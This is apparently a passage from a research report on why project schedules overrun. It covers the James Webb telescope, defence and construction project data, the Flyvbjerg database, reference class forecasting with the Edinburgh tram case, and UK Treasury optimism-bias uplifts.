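The James Webb Space Telescope is a good example of how much the choice matters. NASA launched it in December 2021 after changing the date many times. Four of the official dates were:

| When NASA set the date | Planned launch | Time expected | Time taken | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | June 2014 | 71 months | 161 months | 2.3 |
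| September 2011 | October 2018 | 85 months | 123 months | 1.4 |
| June 2018 | March 2021 | 33 months | 42 months | 1.3 |
| July 2020 | October 2021 | 15 months | 17 months | 1.1 |

The telescope was 90, 38, nine or two months late, depending on the baseline. In the late 1990s, before it had a formal baseline, planners hoped to launch it in 2007, and measured against that date it was 14 years late.

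The ratios count only the time remaining when NASA set each date, so the forecasts did improve, but all four dates were too early. By 2011, NASA knew its original plan had failed, yet its new date was still more than three years too early.

We can't infer a typical ratio for space projects from one very late telescope, which people remember partly because it was so late. Cost overruns at NASA are similarly uneven, with three of 53 projects accounting for almost half of the total since 2009, according to GAO's *NASA* (2025).

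### Cancelled programmes

Cancelled programmes never get a completion date, so averages based on finished programmes leave them out. GAO describes three weapon programmes that the Pentagon had ended, cut back or was considering ending: an Army combat vehicle (in development for more than seven years), a Navy frigate (more than five) and a control system for GPS satellites (more than 13). GAO attributes all three decisions to long delays caused by development problems.

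Leaving out cancelled programmes makes the record look better than it is. Suppose eight of ten programmes finish with a mean overrun ratio of 1.5, and the government cancels the other two when they have taken 2.5 times their estimated time and are still unfinished. Had those two been completed, the mean for all ten would have been at least (8 × 1.5 + 2 × 2.5) / 10 = 1.7.

NASA had cancelled, stopped or decided to pause four of the 12 projects with no recorded delay. GAO reports that two of these, a launch tower and a small space station for the Artemis Moon programme, were facing delays that their official dates did not yet reflect. *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026) also describes large cost increases and extended timelines for Artemis hardware that NASA later dropped.

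Restarting a programme can also hide delay. The US Army has spent eight years and three acquisition efforts on an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, and GAO reports that it still has no operational version. Nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions will go into storage. Measuring only the third effort would miss most of the delay.

### Changed requirements

Programmes rarely build exactly what they first proposed. Marshall and Meckling describe a guidance system that was supposed to weigh a few hundred pounds but weighed a ton, and a programme that planned 15 test articles but needed 45. Customers also asked for changes when they learned more about enemy weapons. An estimator could then say that the original forecast was for a different product.

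Marshall and Meckling did not accept this excuse. The officials who approved a missile wanted a certain range and accuracy by a certain date, and they used the estimate to forecast when they would get it. A redesign needed to reach the promised performance is therefore part of the forecasting error. The argument is weaker when the customer asks for something new. For example, NASA's decision to give Orion a docking system was one of several reasons for the capsule's new baseline in 2021, so part of the delay since the original date is due to the added work.

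Requirements can also shrink, which makes a delay look smaller. The US Air Force is replacing the radar on its B-52 bombers and has dropped five of the 25 capabilities it had planned to integrate, but production will start nearly 31 months late. Most of the 22 systems in the RAND study also fell short of their expected performance in some respect, usually slightly. Their overrun ratios would have been larger if they had been held to the original requirements.

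### Incentives to promise early dates

Marshall and Meckling thought the optimistic bias was easy to explain. Contractors wanted the armed forces to accept their proposals, and the armed forces wanted money from the Defense Department and Congress. Under the usual contracts, the government covered a contractor's costs and paid a fee on top, so contractors were penalised little for estimating low.

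Four transport and tanker aircraft had an average cost ratio of only 1.2. Airlines could buy similar planes commercially, which left less room for an unrealistic price. But these aircraft also used mostly proven parts, so it's unclear whether the ratio was low because the proposals were honest or because the engineering was easy.

Incentives can distort ratings of a technology's maturity as well as schedule estimates. In a current Army programme for a short-range air defence missile, the programme office found that some critical technologies were less mature than the contractors had reported. Officials couldn't say for certain why, but suggested that the contractors might have used a looser definition of maturity. A reviewer who uses readiness levels to adjust a schedule should therefore get the ratings from someone who isn't competing for the work.

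## What do overruns in very large construction projects show?

Average schedule overruns in large construction projects range from about zero for solar farms to 65% for nuclear power plants. Most of the figures come from a database that Flyvbjerg and others, mainly at Oxford, have built over more than two decades.

### How the database was assembled

The first version of the database, published in 2002, held costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) explain in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* that it now covers more than 16,000 projects of 23 types. They take figures from owners' accounts, audits, official reports and academic studies, and reject interviews, questionnaires and newspaper articles. They measure overruns from the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building, so they don't count earlier growth in the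 estimate.

The sample isn't random, because only some owners keep good records and agree to share them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that such owners manage projects better than most, so other owners' overruns are probably larger. This is plausible, but auditors may focus more on troubled projects, which would bias the sample toward larger overruns.

According to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023), 8.5% of the projects met their estimates of both cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in the magazine strategy+business, reports that the other 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. These figures don't show how many finished on time, because a project that finished on time but cost 1% too much would be counted in the 91.5%. The database also isn't limited to giant construction projects, since 5,360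 of the 11,011 projects in the 2026 cost comparison are computing projects.

### Schedule overruns by type of project

The 2026 paper gives only cost overruns. The best breakdown of durations is in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric project:

| Project type | Projects | Mean schedule overrun | Share finished late | Mean cost overrun |
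|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 39 | 0% | 22% | 1% |
| Transmission lines | 50 | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Roads | 963 | 20% | 71% | 24% |
| Tunnels | 56 | 22% | 50% | 38% |
| Wind farms | 53 | 22% | 64% | 13% |
| Bridges | 51 | 23% | 74% | 32% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 124 | 36% | 76% | 31% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 42% | 80% | 96% |
| Railways | 308 | 48% | 80% | 41% |
| Nuclear power plants | 191 | 65% | 93% | 122% |

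A low average overrun doesn't rule out long delays. Transmission lines overran their schedules by a mean of 8%, but only 12% of them finished late, so the late ones must have overrun by about two thirds or more on average. Dams took 100 months on average, 27 months longer than planned, and their overruns have not shrunk in 60 years.

*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a consultants' report for a Swiss energy foundation, gives the full distribution of schedule overruns for 200 nuclear projects, made up of 177 power plants and 23 waste stores. The median overrun was 40%, and a fifth of the projects overran by more than 104%. A nuclear project estimated at ten years would therefore have a 50% chance of finishing within 14 years and an 80% chance of finishing within just over 20. The worst project took 23 times as long as planned and alone adds 11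 percentage points to the average overrun.

For some project types, including the Olympic Games, the researchers have published only cost figures. The 21 Games in the database cost 157% more than estimated on average, and 16 of them overran by more than half. We can learn little about delay from these figures, because the opening ceremony has a fixed date and organisers in trouble usually have to spend more rather than finish late. Cost overruns are a poor guide to delays even in projects that can run late. In the nuclear data, cost and schedule overruns have a correlation of 0.39, so one accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other.

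### Recent studies of energy projects

Greig, Techau and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems*, measured schedules for 401 clean-energy and related industrial projects completed between 1980 and 2023. The mean schedule overrun was 51%, or 39% without nuclear power. It was also 39% for projects completed since 2000, including nuclear ones. Without nuclear power, the average cost overrun was 17%, less than half the schedule overrun. In the weapon programmes of the 1950s, by contrast, costs had grown far more than schedules.

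Plants that make hydrogen by electrolysis had the largest delays, and solar farms had the smallest. The sample leaves out projects that were never funded or never finished.

A separate study by Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu covers 662 energy projects in 83 countries. Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* reports that nuclear plants in this study overran their schedules by 64% on average and geothermal plants by 58.8%, while solar farms finished close to schedule. Hurley, writing for Boston University, reports that the average project took almost two years longer than planned.

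The nuclear figure is almost identical to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 65%, but the two samples may overlap, because researchers in this field often reuse one another's data. For example, *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a review of published research, lists a 2014 study with 39 solar farms and 50 transmission projects. The average cost overrun was 1% for the solar farms and 8% for the transmission projects, the same as in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's table.

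The zero figure for solar farms also comes from very few projects. Greig and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10,000 renewable energy projects that found persistent and worsening delays this century, whatever the type or size. The findings may differ partly because researchers measure delays from different starting points. Power Magazine reports that American solar and wind projects now wait five years or more for a grid connection, up from two years in 2008. If most of that wait comes before the final investment decision, a solar farm can be built on schedule and still open years after its developers first hoped.

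### Why repeated modules may help

Flyvbjerg attributes these differences to whether a project repeats a standard module many times or is a one-off. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders can correct a mistake made on the first row when they install the second, and they can test a new method on a few panels before using it everywhere. The builders of a one-off project have to get most things right the first time.

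Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Four Ways to Scale Up*, describes a programme he helped plan in Nepal that built 20,000 schools and classrooms. The planners used three basic designs and chose between them according to the slope of the site. Builders covered 19 districts in the first year, then repeated the process across the country and finished years ahead of schedule. Modular projects can also be useful before they are complete. Tesla began production at its battery factory in Nevada within about a year of starting construction, and had finished only three of 21 blocks when it formally opened the factory.

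These examples are selected successes. In 2026, Flyvbjerg and colleagues tried a statistical test, again using only costs. The projects they classed as modular (solar farms, transmission lines, wind farms and pipelines) went 12% over budget on average, compared with 54% for all others.

But the researchers chose these four types after ranking all 23 by average cost overrun, and these four have the lowest averages. Any label given to them would have passed the test. The researchers had reasons for the choice, since pipelines do consist of standard parts, but they acknowledge that there is no generally accepted way to measure modularity. They ask others to repeat the test with new data.

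The evidence from schedules is weaker. Wind farms overran their schedules by 22% on average, the same as tunnels, and a larger share of wind farms than tunnels finished late. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's table, only solar farms and transmission lines clearly did better than ordinary transport projects.

Building many projects of one type doesn't seem to be enough to reduce overruns. Companies have built hundreds of nuclear reactors, but the Swiss report found no fall in cost overruns over time. Power Magazine attributes this to designs and safety requirements that became more complex faster than builders learned. Experience probably helps most when the next project is nearly the same as the last.

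### The dispute over samples, baselines and causes

In 2018, the construction researchers Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called some of Flyvbjerg's findings "myths" and "fake news". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. The argument was about costs, but most of it also applies to schedules.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the original 258 projects were unrepresentative and too few, and accused the researchers of picking data to suit their case. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that they had used every project with reliable data and had warned in 2002 that the sample was probably unrepresentative. They added that 55 of 58 Australian projects (95%) in one of Love's studies had gone over budget, compared with 86% in their own sample.

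Overruns are clearly common, but their average size depends on the sample. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) reported that the original 167 roads went 20.4% over budget after adjusting for inflation. Studies of 102 Swedish and 138 Korean roads, both listed in *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, found overruns of about 11%. The 2,086 roads now in Flyvbjerg's database average a 15% overrun. The sample may be large enough, as the reply argues from the statistically significant results, but significance doesn't make a sample representative. Outsiders can't easily check the data because many owners share it only in confidence.

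Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also wanted to measure overruns from the budget at the time of contracting, which usually gives a smaller figure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that this is the right baseline for judging contractors, but that measuring from the budget at the decision to build shows whether the people who approved the project had accurate information. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have the better case, since an estimate made after approval can't have informed that decision.

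The disagreement about causes is harder to settle. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attributed overruns to changes in scope and the complexity of the work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues maintained that planners fail to allow for these because of optimism or misrepresentation. They argue that if the errors were honest and random, projects would come in under budget about as often as over it.

The Niagara Tunnel in Canada fits both accounts, because difficult rock delayed it and the owner had greatly underestimated that risk. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that the owner had added 36 weeks to the tunnelling schedule, calculating that this gave a 90% chance of finishing on time. The tunnel opened 42 months late. The boring machine advanced about 6 metres a day in the difficult rock instead of 14.5. At those speeds, boring the 10.2 km would take about 1,680 days instead of 700, which accounts for about 32 months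 of the delay.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) models a reactor that takes 98 months to build instead of 72. It attributes about 16.6 of the extra 26 months to rework and low productivity, and assumes that supply-chain delays caused the rest. A breakdown like this helps a builder decide what to fix, but it can't show why planners expected 72 months.

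Most errors go in one direction, which rules out random errors centred on zero but doesn't show that planners are psychologically biased. Scope may grow more often than it shrinks, and choosing the lowest of several unbiased bids also produces overruns. Planners have told interviewers that they lowered cost figures to get projects approved. This is direct evidence of misrepresentation, but interviews can't establish how common it is. Whatever caused past overruns, forecasters can use them to correct a new forecast, provided that the new project will face similar pressures.

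### Can ignorance of the difficulties be useful?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating a project's difficulties can be good. He thought people also underestimate their ability to solve problems, so an accurate view of the difficulties would put them off worthwhile projects. Someone who doesn't foresee the difficulties starts the project, runs into them and finds solutions, sometimes with unexpected benefits. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand and believed it was typical.

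Hirschman's evidence came from 11 development projects, and several that he counted as successes failed soon afterwards, including a paper mill in Pakistan. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) reports a test of his theory on 2,062 projects. Only about a fifth fit the theory, with benefits exceeding the forecast by more than costs did.

Lavagnon Ika, who studies project management, reached the opposite conclusion from a survey about 161 World Bank projects. Each supervisor recalled one project and rated its performance on a seven-point scale. Ika found the pattern of high costs and disappointing benefits in only 3% of the projects and Hirschman's pattern about four times as often.

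Flyvbjerg objects that people remember their projects as more successful than they were, and that Ika counted four points on the seven-point scale as success and only three as failure. The first objection is stronger, because random answers would fall in the failing range 43% of the time, so the uneven split can't by itself explain a failure rate as low as 3%. The supervisors also chose which project to recall and may have favored successful ones. Even in Ika's data, Hirschman's pattern appeared in only about 12% of projects, so neither dataset shows that it is typical.

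Neither test quite shows whether an accurate forecast would have stopped a worthwhile project, which was Hirschman's question. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost $100 million and bring benefits worth $200 million, but it costs $150 million and brings $180 million. Flyvbjerg's test counts this railway against Hirschman because it has a cost overrun and a benefit shortfall, yet it was still worth building. The planners' ignorance was useful only if funders would have refused the project had they known the true figures. To find out how often that happens, researchers would also need to study good projects that accurate forecasts had stopped.

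The Sydney Opera House may be such a case. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* questions whether its backers would have dared to choose the design if they had foreseen the technical problems. Construction began in 1959 and finished about ten years after the planned date of 1963, but the building now attracts more than seven million visitors a year. Optimism also gets bad projects started. The Cato Institute's *Megaprojects* quotes an evaluation of the Channel Tunnel which concluded that the British economy would have been better off without it.

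### What construction can tell us about research

A research team can apply these figures by asking how much of its plan repeats earlier work. Running a standard experiment on another 50 samples is like adding panels to a solar farm. Inventing a new experiment is closer to building a first-of-its-kind plant, so, based on the construction data, its estimate probably needs a larger correction and a wider range.

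Construction overruns can't be used directly to correct research schedules, because construction projects have fixed deliverables. By the time the schedule starts, the owner has chosen what to build and engineers usually have good reason to think it possible. Builders also rarely abandon a half-finished bridge, whereas developers often drop projects that miss their targets. Researchers may change their goal or find that it can't be reached, so the 65% average overrun for nuclear plants isn't an upper limit for research.

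## What is reference class forecasting, and does it improve forecasts?

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. A planner collects data on the overruns of similar past projects and uses their distribution to adjust a new estimate. Its best-known illustration is a textbook project that Kahneman started in Israel in the 1970s.

### The curriculum team

Kahneman had brought together teachers, psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development, to design a high-school course on judgement and decision making. After about a year, Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and felt they were doing well. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers centred on two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

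Kahneman then asked Fox how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish, about four times as long as it had expected. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook.

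Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence for the outside view. That seems right, since it was one team and Fox was working from memory. The story is better evidence that people can know how similar projects went without using that knowledge, because Fox had also guessed about two years just minutes before giving those figures.

### The procedure, step by step

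Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps: choose a class, establish its distribution and compare the new project with it. For a schedule, the work looks like this:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Find the estimated and actual duration of each, measured from the stage that the new project has reached.
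3. Divide actual by estimated duration and put the overrun ratios in order.
4. Decide how large a risk of finishing late is acceptable.
5. Find the ratio that matches this risk and multiply the new estimate by it. For a 20% risk, that is the ratio that 80% of the past projects did not exceed.

The ten weapon systems in the RAND study had ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5. If engineers estimate that a similar system will take four years, P50 is 4 × 1.5, or 6 years, because the fifth and sixth ratios are both 1.5. Eight of the ten systems had a ratio of 1.6 or less, and the next had 2.0, so P80 is between 6.4 and 8 years.

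Any estimate above 6.4 years rests on only two systems. Even if the ten systems were a random sample, there would be an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that all of them fell below the true P80, which would then be more than ten years. The chance that all ten fell below the true P90 would be 35%. With 20 projects, these chances fall to about 1% and 12%. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) recommends at least 20 to 30 projects, which is reasonable for a P80 but still rather few for a P90.

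The acceptable risk of an overrun depends on who bears it. For a single project with no access to extra money, Flyvbjerg recommends a budget with an 80–90% chance of being enough. For a funder with many projects, he recommends a 50% chance (P50), because savings on some projects can pay for overruns on others. If overruns are skewed, though, a funder with many projects, such as the owner of hundreds of pipelines, needs to budget for the mean overrun rather than the median.

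### Edinburgh's trams

The British government adopted reference class forecasting for large transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg describes this as the method's first use in practice. The Department for Transport's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004) covered only construction costs, because there was too little data to set corrections for duration.

That October, the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the new figures to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, known as Line 2. Its promoters expected it to cost £255 million plus 25% for contingencies and optimism, or about £320 million. The figures came from 46 rail projects in a class that Flyvbjerg and colleagues had helped to assemble. Half of these projects had gone over budget by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. Applied to Line 2, these overruns implied a 50% chance of staying within £357 million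 (the P50) and an 80% chance of staying within £400 million (the P80). The promoters' total therefore had a less than even chance of being enough. Arup thought its own estimates were probably too low as well, because the class measured overruns from the decision to build and Line 2 was at an earlier stage.

Nobody can check that forecast, because the city built a different scheme, which was meant to run from the airport to Newhaven. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias*, this scheme's planners listed the possible problems, judged the probability and cost of each, and ran a computer simulation to find an allowance with a 90% chance of being enough. The final business case of December 2007 put the total cost at £498 million, including just under £49 million for risk. Based on the reference class of rail projects, even a 50% chance of being enough would have required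 an allowance of roughly £180 million.

A shortened Edinburgh tram line opened in May 2014, almost three years late, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Live breaking news Edinburgh Tram Inquiry report published today* (2023). It opened about 77 months after the final business case instead of the planned 43, an overrun ratio of 1.8. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* gives the inquiry's best estimate of the cost as £835.7 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the cost overrun at 52% after inflation, between the 50th and 80th percentiles for the reference class of rail projects. Overruns of this size are common for rail projects, although the full planned line would have cost more.

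The simulation went wrong because the planners assumed that the design would be finished and the underground pipes and cables moved before the main construction contract began, and neither happened. Moving the pipes and cables alone cost about £50 million more than planned, against a risk allowance of about £11.5 million. When someone suggested adding £25 million in case the design changed, a manager at the project company replied in capital letters that alarm bells were ringing.

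Flyvbjerg and Budzier concluded that the simulation had increased optimism instead of reducing it. They were partly judging a rival to their own method, but the result supports them. But one project isn't enough to validate a distribution of overruns, and the tram forecasts based on the rail reference class covered only cost.

### Tests against other methods

*Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* reviews most of the published comparisons. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote it and has a stake in the method, since the firm's database now includes Flyvbjerg's. The review includes a study in which another method performed better. The table also includes a newer test, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam's *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*.

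| Projects | Forecast tested | Result for reference class forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| 56 construction projects | Cost and time | More accurate than simulation and than methods based on progress so far |
| 52 projects in various industries | Cost and time | Improved the original forecasts by 2.6 percentage points for cost and 4.3 for time, on average |
| 420 buildings in Turkey | Cost | Most accurate before the design stage, but simple regression did better after it |
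| 11 water projects, compared with 30 others | Cost | Mean error of −3.5% instead of 5.2%, with less scatter |
| Infrastructure projects in Saudi Arabia | Cost | Less accurate than a model based on the causes of past overruns |

The Turkish study tested the method properly, because the researchers built their reference class from three quarters of the buildings and made forecasts for the rest. In the water study, the typical error (the square root of bias² + variance) was about 6.9% with reference classes combined with risk analysis, and 10.9% with the ordinary method. But the two methods were used on different projects, and the researchers measured errors only from the award of the contract, after much of the uncertainty had been resolved.

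Some of the other evidence in the review is weaker than it looks. Two studies of offshore wind farms found that adding 30% to the schedule would make a project more likely to finish on time, but any extension would do that. The review also uses a hypothetical bridge as an example of a project said to have benefited from combining the inside and outside views.

Only the top two rows of the table concern time. In the first, *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that reference class forecasting beat the usual alternatives for both time and cost. In the second, Servranckx and colleagues asked project managers which properties make projects similar, and used the answers to form classes. Classes based on one shared property improved time forecasts by 2.2 percentage points on average, and classes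 based on five improved them by 6.9. The 6.9-point figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers found the best number of properties by trying several on the same 52 projects, and requiring five shared properties must leave few projects in each class.

When Servranckx and colleagues also added an allowance for the variation within each class, time forecasts became 6.4 points worse than the original estimates, which they suggest was an overcorrection. Safety margins normally have this effect because most projects finish before their P80 date, so that date is a poor estimate of when a typical project will finish. An organisation that judges its forecasts by average error should use a central estimate and state the P80 separately.

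A larger study, of 399 people forecasting political events, found that training in probability improved accuracy, and that using comparison classes and base rates contributed most. This supports the general idea of reference class forecasting, but the forecasts weren't about how long work would take.

Reference class forecasting probably does better than an unaided early estimate when the past projects are numerous and similar. For schedules, this conclusion depends mainly on two studies that cover 108 projects in total and share an author, Vanhoucke. None of the samples above consists of research projects.

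### Which class is the right one?

A project belongs to many classes. Kahneman and Tversky's example was a publisher predicting the sales of a new book, who could compare it with the author's other books, with books on the same topic or with hardback novels in general. The broadest class has the most data but may have little in common with the book. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only a few. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem.

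The choice of reference class can make a large difference. In data compiled by Oxford Global Projects, 1,318 computing projects worldwide had a median schedule overrun of zero, and 80% of them overran by no more than 58%. For 36 British computing projects, the median overrun was 51%, and 80% overran by no more than 140%. A British computing project estimated at four years would therefore have an 80% chance of finishing within 6.3 years according to the worldwide class, but within 9.6 years according to the British one. Both classes have more than the 20 projects that the firm considers necessary.

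Planners can partly solve the problem of choosing a reference class by setting some past projects aside, forecasting them from each candidate class and seeing which class gives the most accurate forecasts. Batselier and Vanhoucke made a similar comparison of classes ranging from a whole sector down to a single company, and the company's own projects gave the most accurate cost forecasts. A narrow class won't always be best, however. A study of 65 projects at a chemical company concluded that reference class forecasting suits only large, homogeneous projects, because it needs uniform groups of projects that many firms don't have.

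If the data don't show which reference class is best, a planner should calculate the correction from several plausible classes and report the range. Reporting only a P80 of 6.3 years would hide that another reasonable class adds more than three years.

### Choosing a convenient class

A planner who wants an early date can pick the reference class with the smallest overruns. For Edinburgh's trams alone, analysts have had at least four classes to choose from. Besides the 46 rail projects, official guidance included a class of 13 unusual civil engineering projects, Flyvbjerg and Budzier used 63 light-rail projects, and the University of Oxford's *Reference class forecasting*, a later report for the city, used 152. The obvious safeguard is to have someone with no stake in the result choose the class before seeing what correction it gives.

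Optimism can also return after planners choose a reference class, when they judge whether their project is riskier or safer than the class. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn against lowering the correction without objective evidence. The Edinburgh planners, for example, expected their procurement strategy to reduce risk but had not yet tested it. Fox's answer that the curriculum team was below average is valuable partly because it was against the team's interest.

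*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a study of how officials drew up a budget using reference class forecasting, argues that bias is unavoidable in estimation, so attempts to remove it are futile. The study usefully warns that people still make judgements when they use a statistical method. But a method can leave some bias and still reduce the average error, as the tests above suggest.

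### Projects that never finished

Most databases of overruns leave out abandoned projects, just as averages for weapon programmes leave out cancelled ones. They also leave out projects still under way, so a project that started a few years ago is included only if it finished quickly.

The remedy is to count unfinished projects as well, which can change the forecast substantially. Suppose that, of the teams Fox remembered, those that finished did so at an even rate between seven and ten years. Their median is 8.5 years. But only 60% of the teams finished, so half of all the teams had finished by about 9.5 years, which is the P50 for a new team. There is no P80, because the chance of finishing never reaches 80%. A forecaster in this position should give both the probability of finishing and the time the work will take if it does finish.

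Standard statistical methods can include projects that are still running, because the time a project has taken so far is a minimum for its total duration. These methods need a list of every project that started, which is harder to get than a list of successes.

### Padding and gaming

Planners who expect a reviewer to lengthen their schedules may submit shorter estimates to offset the correction. Cautious planners may instead add their own margin. If a team expects to need 10 months but submits 15 to be safe, and the reviewer multiplies that by 1.5, the schedule becomes 22.5 months and allows for the same delays twice.

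Double counting is easy to avoid if everyone separates the base estimate from the margin. Oxford Global Projects removed contingency from past cost estimates to prevent it. Reviewers also need to recalculate the overrun ratios regularly, because ratios from before the rule took effect come from planners who had no reason to adjust to it.

Deliberate understatement is harder to deal with. Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, accepts that people can game any method and says that better methods also need better incentives. Flyvbjerg wants independent reviewers to check a forecaster's record on earlier projects, and investors to bear the risk of a wrong forecast. Checking records is especially useful because planners who always submit low figures to offset the correction will have larger overruns than the rest of the class.

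### Could a longer schedule slow the work?

Builders say that people spend a reserve simply because it is there. The same may happen with time, an effect known as Parkinson's law. The students in Buehler and colleagues' computer exercise said they usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline, which suggests that they would often have finished later if the deadline had been later.

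The usual answer is to separate the forecast from the target. A manager can ask the team to aim for its own date, promise outsiders the P80 date, and keep control of the time in between. Flyvbjerg recommends something similar for budgets, with tight contracts and continued pressure on costs. This may work less well for schedules, because the later date is hard to hide from the people doing the work.

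The tests of accuracy can't show how much a corrected schedule affects the pace of work, because most of them applied corrections to projects that had already finished. When a team is given a corrected schedule during a project, it might finish on the corrected date because the forecast was good or because the team slowed down. To distinguish these explanations, an organisation could give some teams the corrected schedule and keep it from others, then compare how long they take.

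### Combining the inside and outside views

A planner who simply applies the class ratio treats every project in the class alike, although the team may know something important about its own. Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 report proposed a way to use both kinds of information:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between experts' past predictions and the results. The lower ρ is, the more the formula shrinks the expert's estimate towards the class average. The best forecast is the average itself if past predictions have been useless (ρ = 0), and the expert's unchanged estimate if they have been perfect (ρ = 1).

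Suppose an editor predicts that a book will sell 12,000 copies, in a category where the average is 4,000. If there are no records for calculating ρ, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the editor could tell which of two books would sell more. If the answer is 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. An editor's own estimate of ρ may be too high, because people tend to remember their successes.

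This formula corrects predictions that are too extreme. It assumes that they are right on average, which the planning fallacy makes untrue for schedules. A planner therefore has to compare the new estimate with the average past estimate, and then shrink the difference:

corrected duration = average actual duration + b × (new estimate − average past estimate)

The slope b equals ρ if actual and estimated durations vary equally, and is larger if actual durations vary more. In the thesis study, students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, with a correlation of 0.77. If the two varied equally, a student who predicted 20 days should expect to take 55.5 + 0.77 × (20 − 33.9), or about 45 days. Kahneman and Tversky's simpler formula gives 28 days, and multiplying the student's estimate by the average overrun ratio of 1.64 gives 33. Both figures are too low because part of this student's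 unusually low estimate is probably error.

Kahneman and Tversky also stated that, under standard assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class. It is 92% as wide when ρ is 0.4, and still 64% as wide when ρ is 0.77, as it was for the thesis students. Someone who knows a project well may therefore have good reason to move the central estimate but not to narrow the range much.

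In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky described their procedure as a suggestion that nobody had systematically tested. The evidence since then is encouraging but limited. In a study of eight car plants, a forecast that combined a reference class with a statistical model had a smaller error than either alone. Oxford Global Projects also concluded that combinations work best overall. A team without a record of its own predictions has to guess ρ, and it should try several values to see whether the decision changes.

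## How do governments adjust project durations for optimism?

The British government publishes corrections for project teams that have no record of past forecasts. Each correction, called an uplift, is a percentage added to an estimate to offset optimism bias, the systematic tendency to expect lower costs, shorter durations or larger benefits than occur. For a development project, the uplift on duration starts at 54%, so an estimate of 24 months becomes about 37.

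HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, sets out the uplifts in its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which accompanies the Green Book, the official manual for judging whether public spending is worthwhile. The figures come from *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), a study the Treasury commissioned from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald.

### Where the percentages come from

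Mott MacDonald looked at 80 large British projects from the previous 20 years and found enough information on 50 of them, each costing more than £40 million. The uplifts are based on the 39 that the government procured in the traditional way, without private finance.

| Project type | Lower uplift | Upper uplift | Average overrun in the study | Traditional projects in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
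| Standard buildings | 1% | 4% | 4% | 14 |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% | 39% | 39% | 7 |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% | 20% | 34% | 3 |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% | 25% | 15% | 13 |
| Equipment and development | 10% | 54% | 54% | 1 |

The Treasury calls the two uplifts the lower and upper bounds, which is misleading. It describes the upper figure as the average bias found at the outline business case, a plan approved well before anyone signs the main contract, so the figure is not a worst case. The Treasury warns that estimates made even earlier may need a larger uplift. The lower figure is a goal for well-managed projects to reach by the time the contract is signed, and Mott MacDonald based it on recent improvements in practice.

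For civil engineering, Mott MacDonald adjusted its recorded averages to get the upper figures. It cut the uplift for standard projects from 34% to 20%; one project with a major environmental problem had strongly influenced the original average. It also raised the uplift for non-standard projects from 15% to 25%. Its general explanation is that it lowered the figures because procurement had improved and it had left out extreme cases, but that can't explain an increase. The adjusted figures put non-standard projects above standard ones, as Mott MacDonald had expected.

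### Applying an uplift

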